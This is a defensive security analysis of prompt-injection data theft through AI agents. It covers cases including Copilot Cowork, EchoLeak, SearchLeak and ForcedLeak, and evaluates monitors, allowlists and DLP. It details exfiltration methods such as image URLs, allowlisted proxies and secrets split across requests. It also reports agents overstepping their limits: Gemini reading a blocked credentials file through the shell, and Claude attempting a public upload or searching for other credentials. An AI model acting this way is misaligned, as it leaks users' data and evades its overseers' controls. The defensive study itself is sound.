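In PromptArmor's demonstration, the victim uploads a skill file that contains an injection, then asks Cowork to review the week's work. Cowork finds the recent documents and obtains a pre-authenticated download link for each one, which lets anyone who opens it download the file. According to the injected text, an outside service makes document previews, so Cowork puts each download link into the address of an image on the attacker's site and posts the images to the user in Teams. When the user opens the message, the images load and the attacker's server receives the links.

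The exception is understandable. Microsoft's own examples of scheduled tasks include a briefing that Cowork sends its user every morning, which would be much less useful if the user had to approve it each time. The user can also already read everything Cowork can put in the message. But the exception doesn't account for outside images, which cause a message to also send information to whoever runs the image server.

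The attack used five lines of injected text in an 81-line file and worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. That is a small test, but none of the trials depended on the exact wording of the user's request. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 selected, Cowork leaked more files than in its automatic mode, including every document from that week's earlier Cowork sessions. The attacker didn't need to know the files' names or locations, because the model identified which ones were recent work.

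The activity display shows that Cowork posted a message but doesn't show the content. The user can see the content only by opening the message, and opening it sends the links.

### Which program made each request

The theft takes four steps, and different programs make the requests:

| Step | Program making the request | Control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Get the download links | Cowork, inside Microsoft 365 | A policy that blocks downloads |
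| Post the message | Cowork, inside Microsoft 365 | Approval for messages to oneself |
| Load the images | Teams, or Outlook if the message is an email | A block on outside images |
| Download the files | The attacker's browser | Links that also require a login |

A firewall around Cowork would not help, because Cowork contacts only Microsoft 365 services, which it needs for its normal work. The files go straight from Microsoft's servers to the attacker, so DLP software on the company's network would never have the documents to search. Only a set of links leaves through the images.

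The company might be able to block the images if the Teams app on an employee's laptop requests them directly, because the company's firewall can detect a connection to an unfamiliar site. But if one of Microsoft's servers fetches them for the app, the company has no traffic to examine, as with ShadowLeak. PromptArmor doesn't specify which happened.

PromptArmor mainly recommends reducing what the user, and therefore Cowork, can open. It also suggests blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, where companies store shared files. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) explains that Cowork can still read files on those sites but can't get download links for them. The policy also restricts employees, who can then use the files only in a browser and can't download them, print them or open them in the Word or Excel apps. A hijacked agent could presumably still copy a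 few sentences from a file into an image address, so the policy does more to limit the size of a leak than to prevent one.

PromptArmor presented the finding as a risk of the product's design, not a specific bug, and reported no fix from Microsoft. A June 2026 version of Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* describes approval for emails and Teams posts but doesn't mention messages users send to themselves. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports that by 19 August Microsoft had fixed a separate flaw that let a service outside Cowork's sandbox make requests to untrusted sites.

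### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Researchers at Aim Security had found a similar leak in the main Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, listed as CVE-2025-32711. An outsider sends an employee an email with injected text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot's search retrieves that email along with internal documents. The model then writes an answer containing an image whose address includes sensitive information, and the employee's browser tries to load the image.

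Microsoft had two controls to prevent this. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed some of the ways to write them in Markdown, the answers' formatting language. The page also had a content security policy (CSP), a list of sites it may load resources from. The browser enforces the list, so it blocked an image from the attacker's site.

The researchers then searched the list for a site that would pass a request on, and found a Teams service that would fetch any address a visitor gave it. The browser contacted the Teams service, as the policy allowed, and the Teams service contacted the attacker. A SharePoint service would also pass requests on, but the employee would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

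Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date Microsoft's fix to May 2025. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected any customers. Ravia believes no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the leak.

The policy that Ravia published also allowed images from bing.com. A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a leak through that entry. The victim clicks a link that points to Microsoft's own website and contains a search query, which Copilot Enterprise Search follows as an instruction. Copilot searches the victim's mailbox and puts the subject line of an email into an image address. The subject line alone can be valuable because many services put login codes there.

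Microsoft's software converted Copilot's finished answer into plain text so that no image in it would load. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the image before the conversion. The request went to Bing's search-by-image service, whose server fetched the image from the attacker's site.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) on its servers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Varonis demonstrated the flaw but reported no observed attacks, and that Microsoft scored it 6.5 while the NVD scored it 7.5. The lower score seems more accurate because SearchLeak requires a click from the victim.

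In both leaks, a firewall on the employee's network would have detected a browser connecting to Microsoft. A decrypting proxy would have been more useful than against ShadowLeak, because the browser's request contained the attacker's full address and the stolen data. But the proxy would still have needed a rule that looked for one web address inside another, and many legitimate services also nest addresses this way.

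### Link previews in messaging apps

Some people message an agent through Slack or Telegram, which request any linked page to show a preview of it. A hijacked agent can reply with a link that points to the attacker's server and contains private data. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that the preview request reaches the attacker just as a click would, so the data has already leaked even if the user recognises the link as suspicious and refuses to click it.

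PromptArmor found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed this way in its default Telegram configuration. Users can prevent the leak by turning off link previews in OpenClaw's settings. In its post, PromptArmor reports no change to the default by OpenClaw or Telegram, and asks messaging companies to let developers disable previews for individual chats or channels.

A network allowlist around the machine that runs OpenClaw would have to include Telegram, or the user could not talk to the agent. The allowlist would not control the program that makes the preview.

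### Controls on what the output can load

Varonis notes that two of the three flaws in SearchLeak are of types web developers have known for years. A website that displays comments from strangers must prevent those comments from loading content or running code in other visitors' browsers. An agent's answer needs the same precautions, because a stranger may have determined part of it. Web security is therefore a closer precedent for these leaks than malware defence.

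A CSP restricts requests from within the program that makes them. It blocked the simplest version of both Copilot leaks, in which the browser would have contacted the attacker directly, but data could still leave because two of the permitted sites would make requests on anyone's behalf. PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork also went through a permitted domain. Varonis advises security teams to treat any permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by visitors as a possible route for data to leave. A CSP entry can include a path as well as a domain, so a vendor can sometimes permit a site's images without permitting its other services.

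Some sites can store data themselves, without sending it to another site. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a leak from the AI assistant in the email program Superhuman, whose policy allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses that domain and can save an answer included in a web address. A request to load an image could therefore submit the victim's emails to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

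A CSP also covers only the page it comes with, so even a perfect policy for Copilot's own page would not affect the images that Teams or Outlook loads from a message Copilot Cowork sent.

An image proxy is a server that fetches images for the reader's program. An ordinary proxy hides the reader's network address from the image's owner but still requests the full image address, including any data in it. The Teams and Bing services were useful to the attacker because they acted as ordinary proxies. Reddy and Gujral recommend a signed proxy, which fetches an image only if its address has a valid cryptographic signature. The vendor's software signs the addresses of images it has approved. The model can't produce the signature, so it can't get the proxy to fetch an address it has made up. This protection disappears if the software signs every image address that appears in an answer.

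Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences against the stages of EchoLeak. They expect a strict CSP, a signed proxy and human approval to stop the automatic image request, and expect DLP-style searches of outgoing content to fail. They ran no experiments, so the comparison rests on reasoning alone. They also mark a strict CSP as a defence against the Teams route, which is optimistic because it works only if the vendor has checked every allowed site for services like the one Teams offered.

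The simplest control is to load no outside images and generate no previews in messages that an agent writes. A work summary rarely needs a picture from an unknown website. Vendors that want to keep images could check each address before loading it, as ChatGPT does with its index of public URLs.

### Approval by tool and recipient

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, bases approval on which tool an agent uses. According to its *Security Advisories*, in August 2025 it began requiring a person to confirm eight kinds of agent action, including cancelling an order and resetting a password, and warned that its agents would ask for confirmation more often. A rule like this is easy to enforce, but it treats a user's morning briefing the same way as an email to a stranger, and people who approve many harmless messages will tend to stop reading what they approve.

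Microsoft's exception for messages to oneself reduces the number of approval requests by taking the recipient into account. It would be much safer if it applied only to messages that can't load external content. Cowork could then send the user a plain-text briefing without asking, but would need approval for one with images from an unknown site.

Requiring approval would not guarantee that the user notices the theft. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* advises people to check the recipients and content before they approve an action. In PromptArmor's attack, the recipient is the user, and the stolen links are in image addresses that a normal view of the message doesn't show. Cowork can display an action's technical details, but few office workers are likely to study them. If the approval window loaded the images, the preview itself could also send the data.

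Cowork users can select "Don't ask again" to skip approval for similar actions for the rest of the conversation. PromptArmor advises companies to prohibit this for actions such as sending email. Otherwise, a user who approves one ordinary message may also be approving a later one that an attacker has influenced.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma found in Salesforce's Agentforce product in 2025, had a much more familiar cause. In the attack, an outsider enters malicious instructions in a web form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. When an employee asks the agent about the enquiry, its answer includes an image whose web address contains customers' email addresses.

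Salesforce used a Content Security Policy to block images from untrusted sites, but its list of trusted sites included my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain, and the browser then sent them the data because the policy allowed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4.

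Whether malware or an agent is sending the data, an allowlist's owner has to check that each domain still belongs to the organisation it was meant for, and remove domains that nobody uses. Malware on a company's network could also have used the ForcedLeak domain if the company's firewall had the same outdated entry. Checking ownership would have prevented ForcedLeak even if nobody had considered prompt injection, but it would not have prevented EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because Microsoft still owned the domains used in those cases.

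Salesforce took back control of the expired domain, according to a Noma statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a site that covers the company. It also corrected the rest of its policy. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports a second restriction, in force from 8 September 2025, which stops agents from producing links to outside sites that an administrator hasn't listed.

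Administrators can still make the list too broad. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, a guide to connecting a newer agent to Google Drive, uses docs.google.com as its example of a site to trust. Superhuman's assistant leaked email through that same domain. Salesforce has separate settings for links and images, so administrators can trust the domain for links only. PromptArmor recommends leaving images off unless the agent needs to display them from that site.

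### Malware that uses a stolen mail account

Malware can also send stolen data through a company's own email system. The attacker first has to steal an employee's password or run code on a computer where an employee is already logged in. A company can defend against this with a second login step, alerts about logins from unfamiliar places, and endpoint software that detects the malicious program. If the data leaves as an email, the company's mail server can scan the message and check whether the recipient is outside the company.

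None of these controls fits the Copilot leaks well. The employee has already logged in and given the agent access, so the attacker benefits from that access without authenticating, as Varonis says of SearchLeak. There is no unfamiliar login to detect and no malicious program on the laptop. In the Cowork demonstration, the employee is also both the sender and the recipient of the message, so a mail rule about outside recipients would not apply, and the agent's records would contain only authorised actions.

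The attacker still has to reach the agent, but that can be much easier than stealing an account. EchoLeak needed only an email that Copilot would later retrieve. SearchLeak required the victim to click a link, and the Cowork attack required the victim to upload a skill, which is closer to opening a malicious attachment.

The cleanup is different too. When a company discovers a stolen mail account, it locks the attacker out by changing the password and ending the active sessions. Changing the password would not remove the cause of the Cowork attack, because nobody stole the password. Cowork loads custom skills from a folder in the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, so the malicious skill would still be available in the next conversation. The company would have to find and delete the skill file, and disable any download links that still work.

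## An experiment on monitoring what a hijacked agent sends

Researchers built most of the leaks described so far to prove that data could get out, so they provide little evidence about whether a company watching its agent's traffic would notice. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly. The four eBay researchers hijacked a small agent hundreds of times, recorded the requests that reached the attacker's server, and tested six defences. Some of their headline figures show less than they appear to.

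### The agent and the 480 runs

The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model that the researchers ran on their own equipment. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. The agent's software fetched the page and added its text to the model's input, which also contained a made-up secret. The agent had a tool for making web requests.

The attacker's instruction was in the page's title, its body text, the text of a link, or its metadata description, which people rarely see. The researchers also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

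Lan and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions favoured the attacker. The agent didn't have to search for the secret, and its system prompt explained only how to call tools.

### What the success figures count

The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least one request reached the attacker's server. This happened in 423 runs, or 88.1 percent. The 89 percent in the paper's abstract matches only the success rate for runs that used redirects.

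A request can reach the attacker without containing the secret, so the paper also reports Leak@k, the share of runs in which any part of the secret appears in the first k requests. The published rates convert to these counts:

| Instruction | Runs | A request reached the attacker | First request contained part of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the secret in one request | 240 | 238 | 232 |
| Send it in four pieces | 240 | 185 | 63 |

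Leak@1 therefore fell from 0.967 to 0.263, a drop of 73 percent. Lan and colleagues present this as a gain in stealth, but under their definition even a small piece of the secret counts as a leak, so splitting the secret should not lower the figure if the agent does what the attacker wants. Either the first request in most of these runs contained none of the secret, which would mean the attack failed, or the researchers measured something other than what they defined.

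The paper's Leak@3 figure for split secrets, 0.158, can't be right under that definition either. Anything in the first request is also in the first three, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. The paper defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which every piece arrived, but gives no value for it. The experiment shows that splitting made the attack less reliable, but not how often an attacker could have reassembled the secret.

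The paper's other headline figure is that 95 percent of successful attacks evaded output checks, but the researchers name no checking software that they ran. The figure means the agent's final reply looked harmless in 95 percent of those attacks, so a check that read only the reply would have found nothing.

In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server. This is good evidence that the injected text caused the requests. These runs don't measure how often a defence would block legitimate work, because the agent can summarise a page that the software has already fetched without making further requests.

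### A secret in four pieces

Lan and colleagues use the term "sharding" for splitting a secret across several requests. ZombieAgent is an extreme example, using a separate URL for each character.

Suppose a company's access keys always consist of 16 capital letters and digits, and its DLP software blocks any request with 16 such characters in a row. A hijacked agent sends the key 7QXM93KDR2TV8WLP to one website in four requests:

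| Request | Piece | Check on this request alone | Check on all pieces so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7QXM | No match | No match |
| 2 | 93KD | No match | No match |
| 3 | R2TV | No match | No match |
| 4 | 8WLP | No match | Match |

A check that joins the pieces can block the fourth request, but by then the attacker has 12 of the 16 characters. The other four have 36^4 possible values, or about 1.7 million, which a program could try quickly if the service doesn't limit attempts. The check therefore has to act before the pattern is complete.

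To do that, the product needs the key itself as well as its format. If it records that the agent has read this key, it can compare each outgoing piece with the key. Only about one in 129,000 random four-character strings would match some part of it. A proxy without that record would have to compare each piece with every key the company owns. With 10,000 keys, about 7 percent of random four-character strings would match part of at least one, which would cause far too many false alarms.

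The check would also have to store the pieces, their order and their destinations, and detect when several hostnames belong to one attacker. If the agent has lasting memory, the check would have to keep this record after the conversation ends.

Another approach limits how much data the agent can send and doesn't need to identify the secret. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates how many hidden bits a message could carry and deducts them from a budget for its destination. The budget refills over time, and when it runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. The monitor counts up to six bits for each character of encoded text. At that rate, a budget of 60 bits would let through two of the four pieces and stop the third, and the attacker would have to guess the remaining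 eight characters from about 2.8 trillion possibilities. But a four-character piece hardly looks encoded, and many ordinary search terms are longer, so a budget strict enough to stop this leak would also interrupt a lot of normal browsing.

A monitor can also perform worse when it reads the full log than when it keeps only a selection. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested Claude models as monitors for attacks spread over many sessions. A model that read the full log lost about half of its detection rate when the attacks became harder to recognise within a single session, even though the log fitted easily into its input. A version that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments did better on both the easier and the harder set of scenarios. This is an early result, because the test used only 54 scenarios per set and one family of models. Software that compares exact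 strings would not have this difficulty with long logs, but it can't recognise a secret that the agent has paraphrased.

Lan and colleagues suggest tracking influence instead. The product would label everything from a web page as untrusted and pass the label on to any tool call that the page influenced. It could then stop a labelled call, however harmless its four characters looked. But a page can influence everything the model does after reading it, so every later call might need the label. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) propose labelling the secret and following where it goes, but they note that this needs information a closed product doesn't expose.

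### What the tests of defences measured

The researchers tested their defences on only one version of the attack, in which the agent opened the page directly, the instruction was in the body text, and the whole secret left in one request. Each row covers 30 runs:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send | Runs in which a request arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
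| Markers around the page's text | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and markers | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

The allowlist result is the clearest, since it blocked all 30 attempts. It is also the least surprising, because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that no reasonable allowlist would include. The Cowork leak, however, went through a domain that was on the allowlist.

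Matching content patterns is the first habit from malware defence that these results might test. The abstract claims that sharding bypasses simple DLP, but no run combined sharding with a content filter, so the claim is an inference. The inference is sound for the two filters in the table. The keyword filter blocks URLs containing words such as "password", which a four-character piece of a key will rarely include. The entropy filter blocks values longer than ten characters with an entropy above 4 bits per character. A value with n characters can't exceed log2(n) bits per character, so this filter can never flag a value of 16 characters or fewer. Even the 20-character key that Lan and colleagues use to illustrate sharding has only about 3.8 bits per character, so it would pass this filter without being sharded.

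That makes the zeros for these filters hard to explain, so the two rows are poor evidence that content filters work. A filter can examine a URL only after the model has written one, yet the agent stopped trying to send anything when the entropy filter was on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such text under monitoring, but they don't explain how it could know about the filter. They also suggest that the model sometimes encoded the secret when the keyword filter was on. But encoded secrets would have passed that filter, and no request arrived.

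*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) objects more broadly to DLP for hijacked agents, because DLP looks for forbidden content when the important question is often whether the agent should have read the file or made the request at all. This is an argument rather than a test result, but the four-piece key illustrates it well.

The abstract also recommends redirect-chain analysis, which follows a link through every redirect to its final address. The "redirect detection" in the table instead blocks numeric addresses, eight domain endings that the researchers considered suspicious, and five words in a URL's path. One of those words appears in the paper's examples of the attacker's URL, so the filter probably caught a word that the researchers had put there. The 240 runs with redirects tested how the agent reached the malicious page, not how the data left, so the benefit of redirect-chain analysis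 is also an inference. Such analysis could have exposed the Bing links that Tenable used against ChatGPT, but not Rehberger's windows.net leak, which involved no redirect.

### Volume and regular timing

Lan and colleagues recommend limiting request rates and looking for patterns across requests, but they didn't test either measure, or any alert based on volume or timing. The small size of the leak suggests that it would be hard to detect this way. The agent needed only one request, or four for a split secret, and the text was about as long as a search query. Unlike SesameOp, the agent didn't have to keep checking for commands, so it made no regular connections that could be detected.

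Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, later tested these alerts on eleven kinds of simulated traffic, including human browsing, malware contacting its operator, and agents calling remote tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The experiment used two widely used security programs, Suricata, which compares traffic with signatures of known attacks, and RITA, which scores the regularity of connections from 0 to 1. Suricata raised almost no alerts, even on decrypted traffic, and RITA scored everything at 0.0.

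Sohail concludes that agents pause too irregularly for RITA to flag them, but the simulated malware also scored 0.0. He attributes the malware's score to the 60-second runs, which gave RITA too few separate connections to analyse. The agents' scores may have the same cause, especially those of one simulated group that sent requests at regular intervals. The experiment included no hijacked agents. It is reasonable evidence that ordinary agent traffic doesn't set off these programs' standard alerts, but it can't show whether a longer recording would distinguish agents from malware.

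A much simpler alert would have worked in the eBay experiment. The user wanted a summary of a page that the software had already fetched, so any further request to an unknown site was suspicious. But a monitor needs the user's instructions to apply that rule, and network traffic doesn't contain them in a usable form.

### What ordinary logs and endpoint software miss

The Cowork leak illustrated two problems for investigators: the log shows only an authorised call, and endpoint detection software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

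The lack of visibility comes from isolation, because the barrier that separates Claude from the rest of the computer also keeps the security software out. Anthropic explains that Cowork appears to that software as a single opaque process. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a detector that finds unapproved agents from records Windows already keeps, such as its lists of running programs and network connections. Records like these can show that an agent is present, but not whose instructions it is following.

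Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results with a small, fast classifier before the model reads them, although this adds delay and will miss some attacks. Rahman and Kim provide some support for a separate check. They asked a small model only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. In one test, it flagged all 80 malicious pages, including pages whose instructions the acting agent had obeyed, and raised no false alarms on clean pages. They treat this result as an upper bound because they had told the model exactly what to look for.

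Anthropic also says that no signal remains after the event. That is a fair claim about a list of API calls, but a record of the whole session can contain more information.

### The transcript as evidence

An investigator has to use malware's code, the files it leaves and its traffic to work out what its author wanted. But an agent's transcript can include the user's request, the page with the injected instruction, and every tool call with its result. In the eBay runs where the final reply looked harmless, a complete transcript would still have contained the request to the attacker's server.

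*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that uses such records. It collects sessions from coding agents on more than 7,200 machines and processes over 10,000 sessions a day. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a work ticket, and the agent then reads login keys and makes a web request. Endpoint software can record the file access and the connection, but recognizing them as suspicious requires knowing what the user asked for.

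On a benchmark that Uber built from its own experience, the system detected 67 percent of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests, it detected every attack and raised three false alarms in 93 tasks. Zero false alarms in 260 tasks is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent, or roughly 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. The system collects its records only once an hour, so a leak that takes one request would normally be over before anyone examined it. Uber has added a separate check that blocks exposed credentials in real time.

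Transcripts can be missing or incomplete. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Mitiga in which an installed skill sent out a developer's whole codebase and left the audit log empty. Li et al. conclude that logs need to be compared with a description of how each skill should behave. That would help, but an empty log contains nothing to compare. *AgentSight* (2025) proposes monitoring from outside the agent's program and linking the model's responses to what the computer then does. This gives an investigator a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own logging.

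Even a full transcript can't prove why an agent acted, because the agent's explanation is only something it wrote. A tool log establishes what the agent submitted and what came back. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well models reconstruct events from such records, using 64 cases from a simulated banking agent. In 28 cases, the answer depended on a table linking the agent's citation labels to documents, which the researchers had withheld. Claude Sonnet made an unsupported claim about the source in 26 of them. It guessed right in 22, but an investigator with the same records could not have verified those answers. Companies that keep transcripts as evidence also need to keep the links between records.

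The transcript may also contain the attack. After the internal exercise in which Claude Code sent out a colleague's credentials, staff at Anthropic shared the working prompt on Slack, then realised that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text. Investigators already handle malware samples carefully, but a sample is mainly dangerous when someone runs it, while injected text can affect an AI tool that only reads it.

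### How far the results generalise

The eBay experiment used one small model, one task and one way of sending data. Lan and colleagues did not test commercial products, partly because that could break the products' terms of service. They consider their success rate a lower bound because they used simple instructions. They also argue that more capable models might carry out injected instructions more reliably.

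In a paper published in August 2026, Rahman and Kim tested six models, including the same qwen2.5:7b, on a similar task, but gave the agent an explicit rule against sending the secret to untrusted sites. Openly worded instructions succeeded in 10 percent of trials on that model, compared with 99 percent of the eBay runs that asked for a single request. When the instruction made the leak look like a routine part of the task, the rate rose to 62.5 percent. The same change raised the rate on the larger GPT-4o from 0 to 40 percent. The eBay figure is therefore not a lower bound, even for the same model, and a model's resistance to crude instructions is a poor predictor of how it will handle better disguised ones.

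Small differences between these rates mean little, since the same GPT-4o test produced 51 leaks in 160 trials on one occasion and 64 on another. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 trials, but Rahman and Kim checked only whether the secret appeared in its reply. They also couldn't determine which of OpenAI's protections was responsible for the result.

Their results on defences agree with the clearest part of the eBay study. An allowlist stopped every attack, which is guaranteed when the attacker's site isn't on the list. Separating the part of the agent that reads the page from the part that holds the secret also stopped the reworded attacks, and the agent still produced acceptable summaries in nine of ten harmless runs. Filters that had to recognise the secret failed when the model changed the secret's form. Rahman and Kim did not test secrets split over several requests, but they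 expect splitting to defeat a check that examines each request separately.

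## Google Antigravity and Claude Code: an agent that works around a block or refuses an order

The eBay agent had the secret in its input from the start and needed only one tool to send it. If an agent has several tools and one blocks a step, the model can try another. It can also refuse to take the step. Malware can switch routes only if its author or operator has supplied another one, and it never refuses to carry out a step.

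### A protected file and a second tool

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around AI agents, in November 2025. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a test from the same month. A developer asks Gemini, the editor's model, to help connect an application to an Oracle product, and gives it the address of an online guide. Hidden text in the guide tells the agent to send code samples and the developer's cloud keys to an outside service that will supposedly help with the work.

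The keys were in a settings file on the project's ignore list. Programmers use this list to keep files out of a project's shared history, and by default Antigravity also stops the agent from opening files on it. When Gemini tried to open the settings file, the file-reading tool blocked the attempt. Gemini then printed the contents through the command line, where the restriction didn't apply.

Gemini put the keys and the code into a URL and had a browser agent open it. Antigravity's browser has an allowlist, but the default list included a public site where anyone can create an address and read a log of the requests sent to it. As with Cowork, allowing the domain allowed every function on it. According to a copy of Google's documentation page *Allowlist / Denylist*, the browser also refuses addresses on a list of dangerous sites, and asks the user before it opens a site that isn't on the allowlist.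 A request-logging site is an ordinary developer's tool, so there was little reason to put it on the list of dangerous sites. If it hadn't been on the allowlist, the browser would at least have asked the developer before opening it.

PromptArmor did not report the leak privately because Google had already said it knew about such risks. Antigravity shows new users a warning about them. In discussing the test, Willison (2025) adds that Google's page for security researchers listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue that the company was working to fix.

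### Fallbacks written in advance and routes found during the task

In this case too, the attacker chose how the data would be sent out, because the hidden text named both the browser agent and the logging site. But Gemini improvised a way around the refusal to get the data. The condensed version of the hidden text that Willison published names the settings file but includes nothing about a restriction on it. In the reasoning he quotes, Gemini had found that two file tools failed and considered that the command line might work.

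A malware author writes the fallbacks in advance, so an analyst with a copy of the program can often find them and block them together. Gemini's workaround was not in the attacker's page or in any program, so an analyst could not have found it by studying the page beforehand. The same agent might choose a different workaround next time. A defender can list an agent's tools and what each one can access, but not its fallbacks.

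An agent can also improvise a route to the outside when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and a safety check stopped it. Nobody had suggested the public site, so this is closer to an invented exfiltration route than anything in the Antigravity test, although an ordinary fault led to it and no attacker was waiting for the report. In 2026 OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which its agents got past network limits without any prompt injection.

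Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls such behaviour overeager. In one example, an agent got a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when a step fails, but a hijacked agent can apply the same persistence to the attacker's task.

The check that stopped the public upload is part of auto mode, in which a separate model reviews Claude Code's riskier actions before they run. When an action is blocked, Claude is instructed to find a safer approach and not work around the block. That instruction only influences Claude, but the software also counts the blocks. After three in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decisions to a person, or ends the session if nobody is there. In PromptArmor's test, Antigravity refused to open a file of credentials and then let the agent carry on.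 A refusal like that is a warning a product can act on before any data leaves.

In Anthropic's original tests, auto mode let through 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the real actions, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action.

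### Why a rule has to bind every tool

Antigravity's restriction applied only to the file-reading tools, so any other program could still read the file. Malware defenders rarely rely on such a rule, because they don't expect malware to use an approved file reader. They use the operating system to restrict the file or the program instead.

Other coding agents also block some ways of reading a file but not others. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a rule against reading a file covers the agent's own file tools and the shell commands that the product recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. The company behind the code editor Cursor explains, in a reply to Der_Simon in the forum thread *Documentation feedback*, that its ignore list always applies to the built-in tools but applies to shell commands only when they run inside the sandbox.

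A sandbox enforced by the operating system covers every program a command starts, however the command is written, but it can leave the agent's built-in tools uncovered. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code's sandbox governs shell commands but not the built-in file reader, and says the most common mistake is believing that it covers both. To protect a file, a user has to write one rule for the file tools and another for the sandbox.

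Google later gave Antigravity a sandbox for the command line. According to documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, it was off by default and available only on macOS when it was introduced. The sandbox stops shell commands from opening files on the ignore list, which would have stopped Gemini's workaround, but it also blocks a lot of normal work. UglyBagOfMostlyWater complains in a post on Google's developer forum, *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, that programs can't reach the software packages installed for a project, because programmers usually put those on the ignore list too. Another user could no longer let the agent run some tests, and had to run them by hand and paste in the results.

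The ignore list works poorly as a security rule because it marks files that don't belong in the shared history, and only a few of those are secret. The complaining user's workarounds were to disable the list between uses or to move its entries into subfolders that the sandbox didn't check. Either one also removes the protection from credentials. This user had also allowed the agent's file tools to read ignored files, so the agent could still use those tools to open files that the sandbox blocked. A short list of files that hold credentials, enforced on every tool, would give better protection with fewer interruptions.

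Rules on outbound requests have the same weakness. Antigravity's allowlist governed the browser, but PromptArmor found three more leaks that didn't need the browser. 0DIN's *Faking the Pipeline* describes another, in which the editor displayed an image from the attacker's server and the image's address contained a key. Anthropic's documentation warns that limiting Claude Code's web fetch tool to certain sites doesn't restrict network access if the agent can also use the command line.

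Claude Code's sandbox sends the network traffic of all shell commands through one proxy, so a script can't avoid the allowlist by using a different program. According to Anthropic, the built-in proxy checks only the hostname and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it would stop an improvised connection to an unlisted site but not a transfer to an attacker's account on a listed site.

### How often models refuse

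An agent's flexibility helps an attacker only if the model follows the attacker's text, and newer models follow it much less often. Several published figures come from tests by the security company Gray Swan, which measure how often an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts:

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
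| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 |

The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.7 are from Anthropic. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from the same benchmark and can be compared directly. Opus 4.7 took a different test, so its lower single-attempt figure doesn't mean Opus 5 is worse.

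The attackers in the Opus 4.7 test could adapt after each failure, but repetition alone could account for the rise to 5 or 6 percent. An attack with a 0.06 percent chance of success per attempt, which rounds to 0.1 percent, has about a 5.8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Someone who wants one company's documents has poor odds against a model like this, but someone who would take data from anybody could send the same email to 10,000 inboxes and expect about ten successes at 0.1 percent.

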